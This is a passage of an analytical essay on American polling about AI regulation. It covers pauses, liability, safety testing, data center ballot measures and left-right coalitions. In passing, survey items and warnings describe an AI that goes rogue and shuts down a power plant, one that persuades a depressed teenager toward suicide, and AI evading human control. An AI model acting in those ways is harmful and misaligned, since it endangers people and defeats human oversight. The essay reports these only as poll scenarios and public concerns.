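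People's priorities for AI policy don't center on catastrophe either. When Anthropic asked about eight areas in which government might act, majorities favored more than a minimal role for government only in privacy (56%) and child safety (52%). Liability for harm came third (49%).

The answers were closer to Owen's concerns when Anthropic asked what would best ensure that AI develops in humanity's interest. Respondents could choose three measures, and 47% chose holding companies legally liable for harm, 44% putting safety ahead of growth, 29% independent watchdogs with real power, and 27% slowing development for safety. Respondents could have taken "safety" to mean preventing extinction or stopping a chatbot from giving a teenager dangerous advice. The survey also took place in late 2025, before the warnings about rogue agents that preceded Quinnipiac's September poll.

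Some people who see a risk of catastrophe don't favor pausing AI development. In Public First's poll, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, while 48% preferred pausing development to continuing it, so at least 15% saw that risk without choosing a pause. Some of them may prefer another remedy, and others may think the benefits are worth the risk.

In AIPI's June survey, 74% of respondents expected AI to matter more in politics than it does today, though people are often bad at predicting what they and others will care about later.

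## Which policies each objection supports

Ruth, Walt, Denise and Owen would all tell a pollster that AI needs more regulation, and so would most people who like AI. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation in October and 12% wanted less. In September, 86% told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Over the summer, 68% told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little to regulate AI.

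These majorities include many people with no strong objection to AI. Navigator Research found that 62% of frequent users wanted more regulation, as did 57% of people who love the technology. In Anthropic's survey, the heaviest users supported government involvement at least as much as the public as a whole.

People who are more pessimistic about AI are more likely to want more regulation. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in the spring, 83% of those who expected AI to have a very negative impact on the country thought the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 57% of those who expected equal good and bad and 43% of those who expected a very positive impact. The 43% could be off by 10 points, because only 7% of the sample, or about 90 people, expected a very positive impact. The very pessimistic made up 22% of the sample, so those among them who wanted more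 regulation made up about 18% of the sample. In total, 65% wanted more regulation, so nearly three-quarters of them were not very pessimistic.

### Why "more regulation" is easy to support

Respondents can ask for more regulation without giving anything up, and the phrase can mean many different things. One person may take it to mean tests for dangerous abilities, another a refund when a chatbot fails, and an AI executive rules that his own company helped write. Gallup found that 97% of Americans thought AI safety and security should be subject to rules. But 54% said the US government should write rules for AI companies, while 53% said the companies should write a shared set together and 16% would let each company write its own.

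Whether people want "more" regulation also depends on how much they think there is already. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analyzes a telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany from June 2023, when the European Union was still working on its AI law. Whether people wanted legal requirements for AI depended strongly on whether they thought the planned law was adequate. Two people who want the same rules can therefore give different answers if one believes those rules are on the way. Respondents who saw AI mainly as a risk also formed their views more ideologically than those who saw it mainly as an opportunity.

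Some people even support both regulating AI and developing it without restrictions. The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025 for *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), asking them to rate several approaches separately. The Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause in AI development, published the results. Among people who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development. But the three approaches with the most support in that group were all forms of regulation, so some people must have supported both.

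### Which policy would satisfy whom

A more specific survey question should separate the objections better. The table shows how far each policy would address each objection. Its entries are inferences from the definitions of the four objections, not survey results.

| Policy | Ruth (AI is wrong) | Walt (distrusts the companies) | Denise (AI is useless) | Owen (fears catastrophe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
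| Stop or slow the most powerful AI | Helps a little | Helps a little | Beside the point | Main demand |
| Keep AI out of some jobs and decisions | Main demand | Helps a little | Helps | Beside the point |
| Make companies pay for harm | Beside the point | Main demand | Helps | Helps a little |
| Require independent tests before release | Beside the point | Helps | Helps, if they test whether AI works | Main demand |
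| Require companies to disclose their use of AI | Helps | Helps | Helps | Beside the point |
| Block local data centers | Helps a little | Helps a little | Main demand | Helps a little |

Each policy gets some support from at least three of the four objections, which is one reason almost every proposal polls well. Only a few surveys can be used to check whether the "main demands" are right.

### Stopping and slowing down

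The most direct test is the 2023 survey by Bullock and colleagues, in which perceived risk predicted support for slowing AI or banning its advanced forms better than distrust of the companies did. That fits the table, where Owen wants AI stopped more than Walt does. But the survey doesn't isolate Owen's objection, because its risk measure covered personal harm as well as extinction.

People in that survey hardly distinguished between the two policies. On a scale from 1 to 7, average support was 4.79 for slowing AI and 4.71 for banning advanced AI. The two correlated at 0.64, and correcting for the unreliability of the questions raises the figure to

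$$\frac{0.64}{\sqrt{0.77 \times 0.79}} = 0.82$$

where 0.77 and 0.79 are the Cronbach's alphas of the two sets of questions. Acquiescence probably isn't the main reason. People rated both "I support" and "I oppose" government regulation that slows AI down. If they had answered consistently, the two averages would add up to 8, and they added up to 8.3.

Support for stopping AI development depends mostly on which other options a survey offers. When Quinnipiac gave people four options for what American AI companies should do, 30% said the companies should stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, and 47% said they should slow down.

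| What people could choose | Poll | Share for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Support or oppose an immediate pause until safety is proven | Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | just under two-thirds |
| A ban on AI more powerful than today's, or no regulation | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 63% |
| Pause development, or continue it | Public First, September 2026 | 48% |
| Stop, slow down, or one of two other options | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 30% |
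| A ban on AI more powerful than today's, or mandatory standards | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 21% |

The AI Policy Institute asked about the same ban in both of its questions. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. At least 42% of voters therefore preferred the ban to no regulation but did not prefer it to safety standards. The institute interprets the 63% more as a rejection of unregulated AI than as a call for prohibition.

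Even that first result depends on the wording. When the think tank Searchlight had people choose between no progress on AI and no rules for it, 30% chose no progress, 34% chose no rules and 36% were unsure. The institute's ban was much milder than "no progress", because it covered only systems more powerful than today's and would end when research proved them safe.

That kind of ban would suit Owen, but Ruth would want a permanent one. The closest result in these polls is Bryson Gillette's finding that 30% thought superhuman AI should never be built, though that group may include people like Owen who think nobody will ever be able to control it. About another third said developers should build it only after confirming that they could control it and make it safe. Support for a ban has not fallen since. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports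 that more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

### Keeping AI out of decisions

Many more people want AI kept out of particular decisions than want it abolished. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports a July 2026 survey of 5,154 adults from an opt-in panel. Depending on the decision, 45% to 54% said nobody should use AI at all in hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure. Fewer than one in ten would let it make any of these decisions without human supervision. In the Wisconsin survey, by comparison, 26.5% agreed that creating AI was wrong regardless of its benefits.

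Ruth and Denise would both vote for these exclusions, Denise because she expects the machine to reject the wrong applicants. The Rutgers researchers asked where people would allow AI, so the answers don't show why people would refuse it. If AI got better at the job, Denise might accept it, but Ruth still wouldn't.

Disclosure is even more popular, perhaps because it forbids nothing. In the same survey, 76% said employers should disclose when AI evaluates workers or applicants, 76% wanted companies to disclose when it makes decisions about customers, and 77% wanted schools to disclose when it evaluates students. Fewer than 6% disagreed with any of these. Because so few people oppose disclosure, knowing that someone supports it tells us little about that person.

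### Making companies pay

Liability seems to suit Walt well, since he wants companies to pay for the damage they do. It was also the most popular measure when Anthropic asked what would best ensure that AI develops in humanity's interest, well ahead of independent watchdogs and slowing development.

The evidence that distrust of companies drives support for liability is weak. If it did, Anthropic's heaviest users, who trusted AI companies more than other people did, should have supported liability less. But their preferences across eight areas of possible government action, including liability for harm, were almost the same as the public's. They also trusted government more, which may have offset the effect of their trust in companies.

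The effects of the company's product seem to matter more. The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that has warned against blocking state AI laws, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans. *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports how many voters would impose major fines or penalties on the company in five situations.

| What the AI did | Share for major penalties |
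|---|---|
| Convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide | 70% |
| Gave instructions to a terrorist | 70% |
| Went rogue and shut down a power plant | 69% |
| Caused a major error in a legal case | 58% |
| Gave a student incorrect study help | 43% |

The rogue power plant is the kind of accident Owen worries about, while the legal error and the study help are closer to Denise's complaint. People were about as willing to punish a company for losing control of its AI as for helping a terrorist, even though only the terrorist case involves a criminal. They were least willing to punish it for a product that doesn't work. That may be because bad study help does little damage, and people might answer differently about a useless product that cost a hospital millions.

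Liability is a weak remedy for what worries Owen, because a court can make a company pay for a power plant but can't do anything after an extinction. Someone whose main fear is catastrophe should therefore rank liability below testing, but none of these surveys reports whether people with that fear do.

### Testing before release

Independent testing, Owen's policy in the table, is popular. Gallup found that 72% of Americans wanted independent experts to conduct safety tests. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 71% supported mandatory safety testing before release and 13% opposed it. Support was lower for national-security testing of the most capable models by the federal government, with 59% in favor and 23% opposed, so people may like testing better when the question doesn't involve the security agencies.

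Some of this support must come from people who aren't thinking about catastrophe. When the institute asked people to choose between mandatory standards and no regulation, 78% chose the standards and 8% chose no regulation. The description of the standards mentioned preventing AI from being used to make bioweapons or evade human control. But the no-regulation option left all responsibility for illegal activity with the users, which Walt would reject whatever he thought about bioweapons.

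Denise could support testing too, if the tests covered whether AI does its job. The institute found that 68% favored a formal review like the one for new drugs and 20% preferred a lighter touch, and "regulation like pharmaceuticals" was among the most popular approaches in Bryson Gillette's survey. A drug company has to show that its drug is both safe and effective. Most proposals for testing powerful AI cover only safety, so they wouldn't address Denise's objection. Neither poll measured whether people wanted proof of safety, effectiveness, or both.

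International comparisons support the link between fear and safety rules. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including the United States, China and India, in December 2025. People who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to agree that it requires regulation, as were people who knew more about it. After accounting for perceived risk, neither trust in technology firms nor trust in government was significantly associated with support for regulation.

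### Data centers

People may want to block data centers for reasons that have little to do with AI. The Annenberg surveys found nearly as much opposition among heavy AI users as among people who don't use AI. The AI Policy Institute tested what opponents want by pairing the options for a local data center in three ways.

| Options | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban it, or allow it with no AI-specific rules | 57% | 21% | about 22% |
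| Ban it, or allow it with AI guardrails | 38% | 47% | 15% |
| Allow it with AI guardrails, or with no AI-specific rules | 73% | 6% | 21% |

Support for the data center ban fell by 19 points when voters were offered guardrails covering safety, security, transparency, extreme risks and job protections such as retraining. The voters who changed their minds were evidently objecting to unregulated AI, and a data center ban was the closest thing they could vote for. Owen and Walt might well accept these guardrails.

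The remaining 38% still wanted the ban. The guardrails didn't cover electricity bills, noise or water, and they wouldn't make AI any more useful, so Denise would have no reason to change her vote. A neighbor who has no opinion about AI but doesn't want a noisy data center at the end of the road would have no reason to either.

The question behind the 73% in the last row gave people no way to reject the data center itself, so the figure doesn't measure acceptance of regulated data centers. Some of the 21% who weren't sure may have wanted to reject it.

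### When rules come at a price

Pollsters often test how firm support is by mentioning a drawback, but many of those drawbacks affect somebody else. In a Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported standards "even if it slows down AI development". But 77% in the same poll wanted companies to stop or slow down, so most respondents already wanted what the question presented as a drawback.

The nonprofit Fathom, which works on AI governance, surveyed 2,036 people in January and February 2026. According to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026), they rated 20 principles for a good future with AI, then rated principles with a cost attached, and finally chose between competing positions. Fathom's *AI Governance* reports that 87% still thought accountability important "even if this creates liability risks for companies", and 86% still thought verification important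 even if it slowed innovation. Walt would not see the liability risk as a drawback, because he wants companies to be liable.

Support was less firm when the alternative was appealing. In the same survey, 90% rated child safety "very important", but Fathom found people split when they had to choose between requiring proof of safety before launch and allowing faster release with continued monitoring.

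Support fell most when a policy meant giving up American control. International cooperation had 47% support, which fell to 34% if the United States would have to cede control. Asked to choose, 49% preferred international coordination and 41% preferred that the country keep full control of its own AI. Without any trade-off, 83% supported slowing the development of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most mental work as well as people) until the risks are better understood. Owen wants tests, a slower pace and a deal with China, and the public supports the first two much more than the deal.

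Competition with China has a much smaller effect on support for domestic rules. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters favored a careful approach and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Swartz, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority of 2,702 voters surveyed in April 2026 chose stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. Republicans were less supportive, but more of them chose the rules than rejected them.

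People do care about the U.S. lead in AI, but they rank it below other goals. A Change Research survey in March 2025 found that a majority wanted to keep the lead, and RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports the same from a survey of 2,000 people. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that in the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said so about protecting workers. About half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

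In these polls, the prospect of giving up control reduces support more than the prospect of falling behind China, possibly because giving up control is part of the deal itself, while voters can doubt that strict rules would make the country fall behind. The polls also differ in their samples and wording, so the comparison is uncertain.

### Choosing between whole proposals

Most of these questions vary one thing at a time. Lundgren and Tallberg varied several at once in a conjoint experiment. Each respondent saw pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI, which varied in their goal (safety or innovation), who would be in charge (governments or technology firms), and whether the rules would be national or international. The researchers mixed these features at random, so they could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

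Proposals that aimed at safety won 12 percentage points more often than those that aimed at innovation, or roughly 56% of the time against 44%. That understates the preference. In about half of the pairs, both proposals would have had the same goal, and a safety proposal must win half the time when it is up against another one. If $p$ is the chance that a safety proposal beats an innovation proposal, then

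$$0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5\,p = 0.56$$

so $p$ is about 0.62. The differences between government and company control, and between international and national rules, were only about a quarter as large, which works out at about 53% to 47% each.

When Fox News asked voters directly about priorities, the split was much wider than in the experiment. *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* reports that 80% put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation, and 19% did the opposite. The wording differed, and people in the experiment also had other features to weigh.

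The experiment comes close to testing Owen's concern, which is mostly about the goal, against Walt's, which is mostly about who is in charge. People's choices depended far more on the goal than on who was in charge. Respondents in Brazil slightly preferred to let firms regulate themselves, and across all seven countries there was no clear preference between governments and firms when the proposals concerned AI at work. Americans did prefer governments to firms, but had no clear preference between national and international rules.

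Someone who distrusts companies may not expect a government to do any better, so a weak preference for government control doesn't mean that distrust of companies is weak. The options did not include Walt's preferred regulator, an independent body that answers to neither companies nor government.

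## Which coalitions the evidence supports

People who disagree about what is wrong with AI can still vote for the same law. *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum*, Mickle's spring 2026 New York Times story, describes Bart and Amy Snyder, farmers in Wolcott, Indiana, who call themselves "hard-core Republicans". When they learned that a data center was coming within 300 yards of their home, Mr. Snyder worried that it would drain the pond where he fishes. He sued to stop it and paid for a campaign to unseat three county officials who supported it. His allies' politics no longer matter to him. "If you're against data centers, we'll join forces," he said.

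The same story follows Jack and Cathryn Gardner, a couple in Boise, Idaho, who learned that AI was making songs with copyrighted music. They started a local branch of PauseAI, a nonprofit that wants to halt AI development, and collected 500 signatures to slow it down. Their complaint sounds like Walt's or Ruth's, but they are petitioning for Owen's policy.

Members of a coalition must agree on a policy, but they can have different reasons for supporting it. Those reasons determine which members leave when circumstances change. All four objections lead to support for some kind of outside control over AI companies, but people with different objections disagree about whether AI should exist at all, who should be in charge of it, and what to do about China.

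### Party, gender and age

In September 2026, 45% of Independents told YouGov that the risks of AI were very serious. That was closer to the share of Democrats (53%) than of Republicans (29%). The gap between the parties is fairly new. The University of Wisconsin–Madison report on its October 2025 survey still called AI "not a polarized issue", and that November Weigel (2025) wrote in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that worries about AI were not tied to one party.

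Gender divides people's views of AI companies more than party does. Echelon Insights' *The New Politics of American Business* reports a January 2026 survey of 1,029 registered voters who were likely to vote. The survey asked whether they had a favorable view of companies in 13 industries, including AI.

| Group | Favorable to AI companies | Unfavorable |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 47% | 37% |
| Women | 25% | 51% |
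| Trump voters | 42% | 38% |
| Harris voters | 30% | 49% |
| Urban | 42% | 38% |
| Suburban | 37% | 42% |
| Rural | 27% | 53% |
| Gen Z | 38% | 39% |
| Millennials | 47% | 38% |
| Gen X | 37% | 39% |
| Baby boomers | 28% | 50% |

Net favorability is the favorable share minus the unfavorable share. By Echelon's figures it was +10 among men and −25 among women, a gap of 35 points, compared with 21 points between Trump and Harris voters. Party alone can't explain the gender gap, because even if every man had voted for Trump and every woman for Harris, the difference between the two camps would account for only 21 points.

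*California AI Compass* also found that among registered voters under 50, men were 44 points more positive than women about AI's future, on the same kind of net measure. Combining gender with age and education widened the gap. College-educated men under 50 were more excited than concerned (+24), while women over 50 without a degree were far more concerned than excited (−61).

Age differences are less consistent across surveys. Baby boomers were the most negative generation in Echelon's survey, but by June 2026 Pew found more concern among adults under 30 than among people aged 50 to 64. Echelon asked about companies, while Pew asked about AI in daily life, and Echelon left out people who were unlikely to vote. That omission is useful for a coalition that needs votes, because many worried young people don't vote, while older women are both worried about AI and likely to vote.

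### Three maps of the public

Three organizations have divided the public into segments, and each had a reason for drawing its map.

*California AI Compass* started with questions about values, risks and feelings toward AI. The researchers used factor analysis to choose among the questions, then ran k-means clustering on those they kept, with four, five and six groups. They chose five groups, partly because those were the easiest to interpret and the most relevant to policy.

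| Segment | Share of Californians | More excited than concerned | Want strong laws | Registered to vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market Optimists | 14% | 72% | 48% | 82% |
| Hopeful Regulators | 23% | 68% | 70% | 93% |
| Pragmatic Skeptics | 14% | 12% | 81% | 80% |
| Alarmed Populists | 19% | 2% | 82% | 89% |
| Cautiously Disengaged | 30% | about 18% | 69% | 83% |

The segments don't match the four objections. Alarmed Populists are strongly anti-corporate, like Walt, and some, like Owen, say AI could end civilization. Pragmatic Skeptics distrust hype and tend to describe AI as a machine, "just a different computer" in one person's words. They partly resemble Denise but also worry about inequality and surveillance. No segment in the report is defined by Ruth's belief that AI is wrong in itself.

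The smallest segments contain about 200 people each, so their figures have a margin of error of at least 7 points. The project's partners included TechEquity Collaborative, an advocacy group, and the report advises legislators on how to build support for regulation. That may affect which segments it calls persuadable. It describes the Cautiously Disengaged as the most susceptible to the industry's message, but they rated it 63% convincing on average, compared with 75% for Hopeful Regulators and 72% for Alarmed Populists.

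The Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that wants to mobilize the public about AI, presents five groups ready for civic action in *On the Razor's Edge* (2025): Tech-Positive Urbanites, Globalist Guardians, Anxious Alarmists, Diverse Dreamers and Stressed Strivers. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) explain the method in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. In June 2025 the foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents placed themselves on 15 sliders, each between two opposite statements. The researchers combined the sliders into a smaller number of uncorrelated scores, then fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which treats each segment as a cloud of people, densest at its center, and lets the clouds differ in size and shape.

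They chose the number of clouds with the Bayesian Information Criterion, where lower is better:

$$\text{BIC} = k \ln n - 2 \ln \hat{L}$$

Here $\hat{L}$ is the probability the model gives to the actual answers, $k$ is the number of quantities the model estimates and $n$ is the number of respondents. With 10,000 respondents, each extra quantity has to raise $\ln \hat{L}$ by at least 4.6 to be worth including. This criterion led to 20 segments. The researchers picked five of them based on people's readiness for civic action and either their concern about AI or how exposed they thought their jobs were.

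The five groups therefore don't cover the whole public, and they are worried and active because the researchers selected them for that. The paper gives sizes for two, 20.2 million Tech-Positive Urbanites and 31.2 million World Guardians (evidently the Globalist Guardians under a new name). The five countries have roughly 470 million adults, so the two groups are about 4% and 7% of the public. The paper's average segment is 5%.

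Tech-Positive Urbanites use AI eagerly and trust it more than most people do, yet they are twice as likely as average to say that AI could soon do almost everything in their job. World Guardians are richer and a little older. They feel their own jobs are fairly safe and worry about future generations, and 60% think there is too little regulation.

Echelon's grouping is the only one of the three designed with industry in mind. The Liberal Patriot describes Echelon as a Republican-leaning firm, and its presentation is aimed at companies that want to know which voters will defend them. Echelon sorted people by their views of all 13 industries.

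| Tribe | Share of electorate | 2024 margin | Net view of AI companies | Net view of data centers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive Deployers | 13% | Trump +6 | +84 | +76 |
| Center-Right Abundance | 17% | Trump +50 | +56 | +51 |
| Center-Left Abundance | 12% | Harris +82 | −6 | −20 |
| Passive Youth | 18% | Harris +23 | −27 | −17 |
| Anti-Green Right | 17% | Trump +56 | −33 | −21 |
| Industry Pragmatists | 12% | Harris +4 | −65 | −31 |
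| Old School Greens | 10% | Harris +50 | −91 | −75 |

City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, used this map to argue for a pro-AI majority. The first two tribes make up 30% of voters, adding Center-Left Abundance makes 42%, and enough of the Passive Youth would make a majority. This count treats tribes as if they voted in blocs. If Center-Left Abundance came to like AI companies as much as Center-Right Abundance does, net favorability would rise by 62 points among 12% of voters. Overall net favorability would then rise by 7.4 points, from −9 to about −2, which is still negative.

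Opponents of AI could make the same mistake. The five tribes with a negative net view add up to 69% of the electorate, but only 44% of voters have an unfavorable view of AI companies, and 21% have no opinion. The survey also had no questions about risks or policies, so it doesn't show whether people who dislike AI companies want laws about them.

### Sanders, Bannon and a shared target

The most visible attempt at a left-right alliance was the Pro-Human Assembly, held in Washington on September 15, 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, a progressive, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, spoke there. Shepard and Birnbaum (2026) report in *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* that each warned of potentially catastrophic risks and of the power AI companies had amassed. Sanders and Bannon therefore share both Owen's objection and Walt's.

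Sanders and Bannon disagree about what to do, and *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (Javaid and Huo, 2026) describes their proposals as "far apart". *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reports that Sanders wants Trump to negotiate a treaty with China to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wants to cut China off from American chips and technology. Sanders favors legislation and was preparing a bill to ban superintelligence. Bannon would prefer executive action because he expects legislation to be complicated and slow.

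These remedies are hard to combine because a treaty needs China's cooperation, which a technology blockade would probably make harder to get. Sanders and Bannon could both support domestic safety tests without settling that dispute, but they would still have to agree on who runs the tests. A regulator under the president's control would suit Bannon better than Sanders while Trump is in office.

An alliance to block a law is easier to hold together than one to pass a law. Weigel reports that in 2025 all but one Republican senator joined every Democrat in opposing a federal law that would have stopped states from regulating AI. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican in the House, defended states' rights, and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, said the AI industry controlled the White House. They didn't need to agree on how states should use their power, as they would have if they had been writing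 a rule themselves.

Sharing a platform can also draw criticism. The World Socialist Web Site's *The "Pro-Human Assembly" on AI* (2026) attacked Sanders and the union leaders Liz Shuler and Randi Weingarten for appearing with Bannon and Amy Kremer, an organizer of the rally on January 6, 2021, and called the joint appearance an alliance with the "fascist right". The site represents a small group on the far left, but larger organizations may hear milder versions of the complaint from their own members.

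People who fear catastrophe also seem to do much of the alliance's organizing. AFP's *Sanders, Bannon warn of AI dangers in rare US left-right alignment* (2026) describes the host, the Future of Life Institute, as a nonprofit focused on existential risks. Kremer chairs Humans First, a conservative group that, according to Mickle, grew out of the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the 2023 statement on extinction. PauseAI gets some funding from effective altruists, whose movement is concerned with AI safety among other causes. This suggests that people like Owen supply money and staff, while people like the Gardners join as members. The members sincerely hold their views, but industry can use the connection against them. A spokesman for an industry-funded political committee told Weigel that Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote an AI safety bill, was a tool of effective altruism.

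### What the data center votes were about

On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures about data centers, and the side that wanted limits won 40. Voters approved 27 measures restricting or opposing data centers and defeated 13 that would have helped or endorsed them (Bonatesta 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement. Limits had also won in all six local votes earlier in the year.

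| Measures that passed | Number | Measures that failed | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial bans | 12 | Non-binding statements of support | 7 |
| Full bans | 5 | Rezoning land for industrial use | 4 |
| Six-month moratoriums | 3 | Adding data centers as an approved land use | 1 |
| Zoning rules | 2 | Upholding terms for talks with a developer | 1 |
| Non-binding statements of opposition | 2 | | |
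| Voter approval for large projects | 2 | | |
| Financial guarantees from developers | 1 | | |

None of these measures concerned what AI systems can do, how companies test them, or who pays when they cause harm. A measure in Grove City, Ohio, requires voter approval for any development that covers over 50 acres, draws over 20 megawatts of power or needs over half a million gallons of water daily. A large enough bottling plant would therefore need a vote, but a data center under all three limits would not, even if it trained a dangerous AI system.

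Journalists also reported mostly local reasons for opposing data centers. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, lists water and electricity demand, land, noise and pressure on the grid. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, points to anger over utility costs and pollution, and to Black environmental organizers who had fought such projects for years. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, adds local control and the speed of AI's expansion. Of these reasons, the speed of expansion comes closest to a view about AI itself.

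The votes are still valuable evidence because they show people acting on their opinions, which polls can't. Their main weakness as a guide to the country is that measures reach the ballot mostly where a project is planned or a campaign has started, and 21 of the 41 were in Ohio. But opposition extends beyond those towns. Trapnell cites a Bowling Green State University poll in which 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers, and the Annenberg panel found opposition rising among both heavy AI users and non-users.

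Someone who wants safety testing could reasonably approach the voters of Grove City, since many of them probably support it, as most Americans do. But their votes are not evidence that they care enough about testing to campaign for it or to choose a candidate because of it.

### Which risks to stress

Campaigners disagree about whether to talk about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at Seismic Foundation, argue that campaigners should lead with everyday harms. They write that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The evidence for this comes from research on other subjects, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody has shown these tendencies affecting opinions about AI.

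Direct evidence comes from a message test in October 2025 with 1,063 Americans. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, people saw four random messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so the ranking is not just noise. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by children. Existential risk scored lowest overall and came last or next to last in most groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

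People had to choose between themes, so one had to come last, and the test can't show whether the losing messages would persuade anyone or whether the winning ones would lead people to sign anything. The focus groups also raise doubts about the winning theme, jobs. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely linked the risk of losing them to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

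Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which can kill millions, did modestly well in the test, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. The results therefore also don't divide neatly between everyday harms and catastrophe. A catastrophe that people can picture may be easier to campaign on than extinction in the abstract.

Other research supports starting with everyday harms. In California, a message about companies using AI and personal data to raise prices was the most effective in every segment except Market Optimists. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) concludes that voters see AI and the cost of living as a single threat from a system rigged for the elite. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find*, apparently describing the same research, reports that AI ranked only 29th of 39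 issues in importance but had risen more than any other issue in a year, passing guns, climate change and abortion.

The opposing argument is that a campaign that never mentions catastrophe will win rules that don't prevent one. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that a campaign about chatbots and teenage suicide could end with age limits or parental controls, which might calm the public without giving any regulator the power to examine powerful models. They hope it will lead instead to safety testing before release, independent audits, liability and protection for whistleblowers.

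Those four measures would carry over to other dangers to different degrees. An audit or a whistleblower law would be useful whatever the danger. A test of how a chatbot talks to a depressed teenager would not show whether it could help build a biological weapon, although the same legal duty to test and the same staff could serve both purposes. Liability pays out only after the harm. Testing before release would miss an accident with a system that a company uses only internally, unless the law also covered internal use. These are inferences about how laws would work, which polls cannot settle.

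The case against talking about extinction was also stronger in 2025 than it is now. Trippenbach and colleagues saw no strong evidence then that public concern about it was growing. Since then, concern as measured by YouGov's question has continued to recover, and Shepard and Birnbaum report that warnings from Silicon Valley researchers about losing control of AI have contributed to calls for action. The Zurich experiments also found little sign that such warnings distract people from present harms. Mickle reports that PauseAI has grown from five local groups to 30, though its Boise branch shows that people can join a campaign to stop AI for other reasons.

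A campaign could focus its advertisements on children and jobs and still include provisions on loss of control in its bill. The risk is that legislators who had heard only about children would trade the other provisions away, and few supporters would notice. If campaigners mentioned catastrophe at least some of the time, some supporters would be ready to object.

### Who would stay for which policy

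No pollster has published how much each of these segments supports testing, liability, a pause and a data center ban, so the estimates below are inferences from the California segments' support for strong laws and their other attitudes.

| Segment | Independent testing | Liability | Pause | Data center ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market Optimists | Split | Split | Leave | Leave |
| Hopeful Regulators | Stay | Stay | Mostly leave | Mostly leave |
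| Pragmatic Skeptics | Stay | Stay | Split | Split |
| Alarmed Populists | Stay | Stay | Stay | Mostly stay |
| Cautiously Disengaged | Mostly stay | Mostly stay | Split | Depends on whether one is planned nearby |

Multiplying each segment's size by its support for strong laws shows where the 70% majority comes from. Alarmed Populists and Pragmatic Skeptics, the most worried segments, contribute about 27 points, the Cautiously Disengaged 21, Hopeful Regulators 16 and Market Optimists 7. Those two worried segments can't form a majority alone, and almost a third of the people who want strong laws belong to segments that are excited about AI.

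Independent testing could keep the support of nearly all of these people, since someone who likes AI can still want it tested. Keeping them behind a pause would be harder. If every Market Optimist and Hopeful Regulator left and nobody else did, support would fall from 70% to about 48%. In Public First's national poll, 48% also preferred a pause, but this is weak confirmation because the samples and questions differ and some people in both segments would surely stay.

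A coalition for liability should hold together about as well as one for testing, and liability gives Walt more of what he wants. A bill that combined the two would give both Walt and Owen a reason to stay, but it would also give the industry two provisions to oppose.

A different coalition would support a data center ban. In Echelon's survey, the Anti-Green Right and the Old School Greens both disliked data centers, although they voted for opposite parties and disagreed about almost every source of electricity. The two groups could vote together to block a data center. If the developer offered to run it on wind and solar power, some of the Greens might accept, but the Anti-Green Right dislikes those industries even more than data centers.

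### What would make them leave

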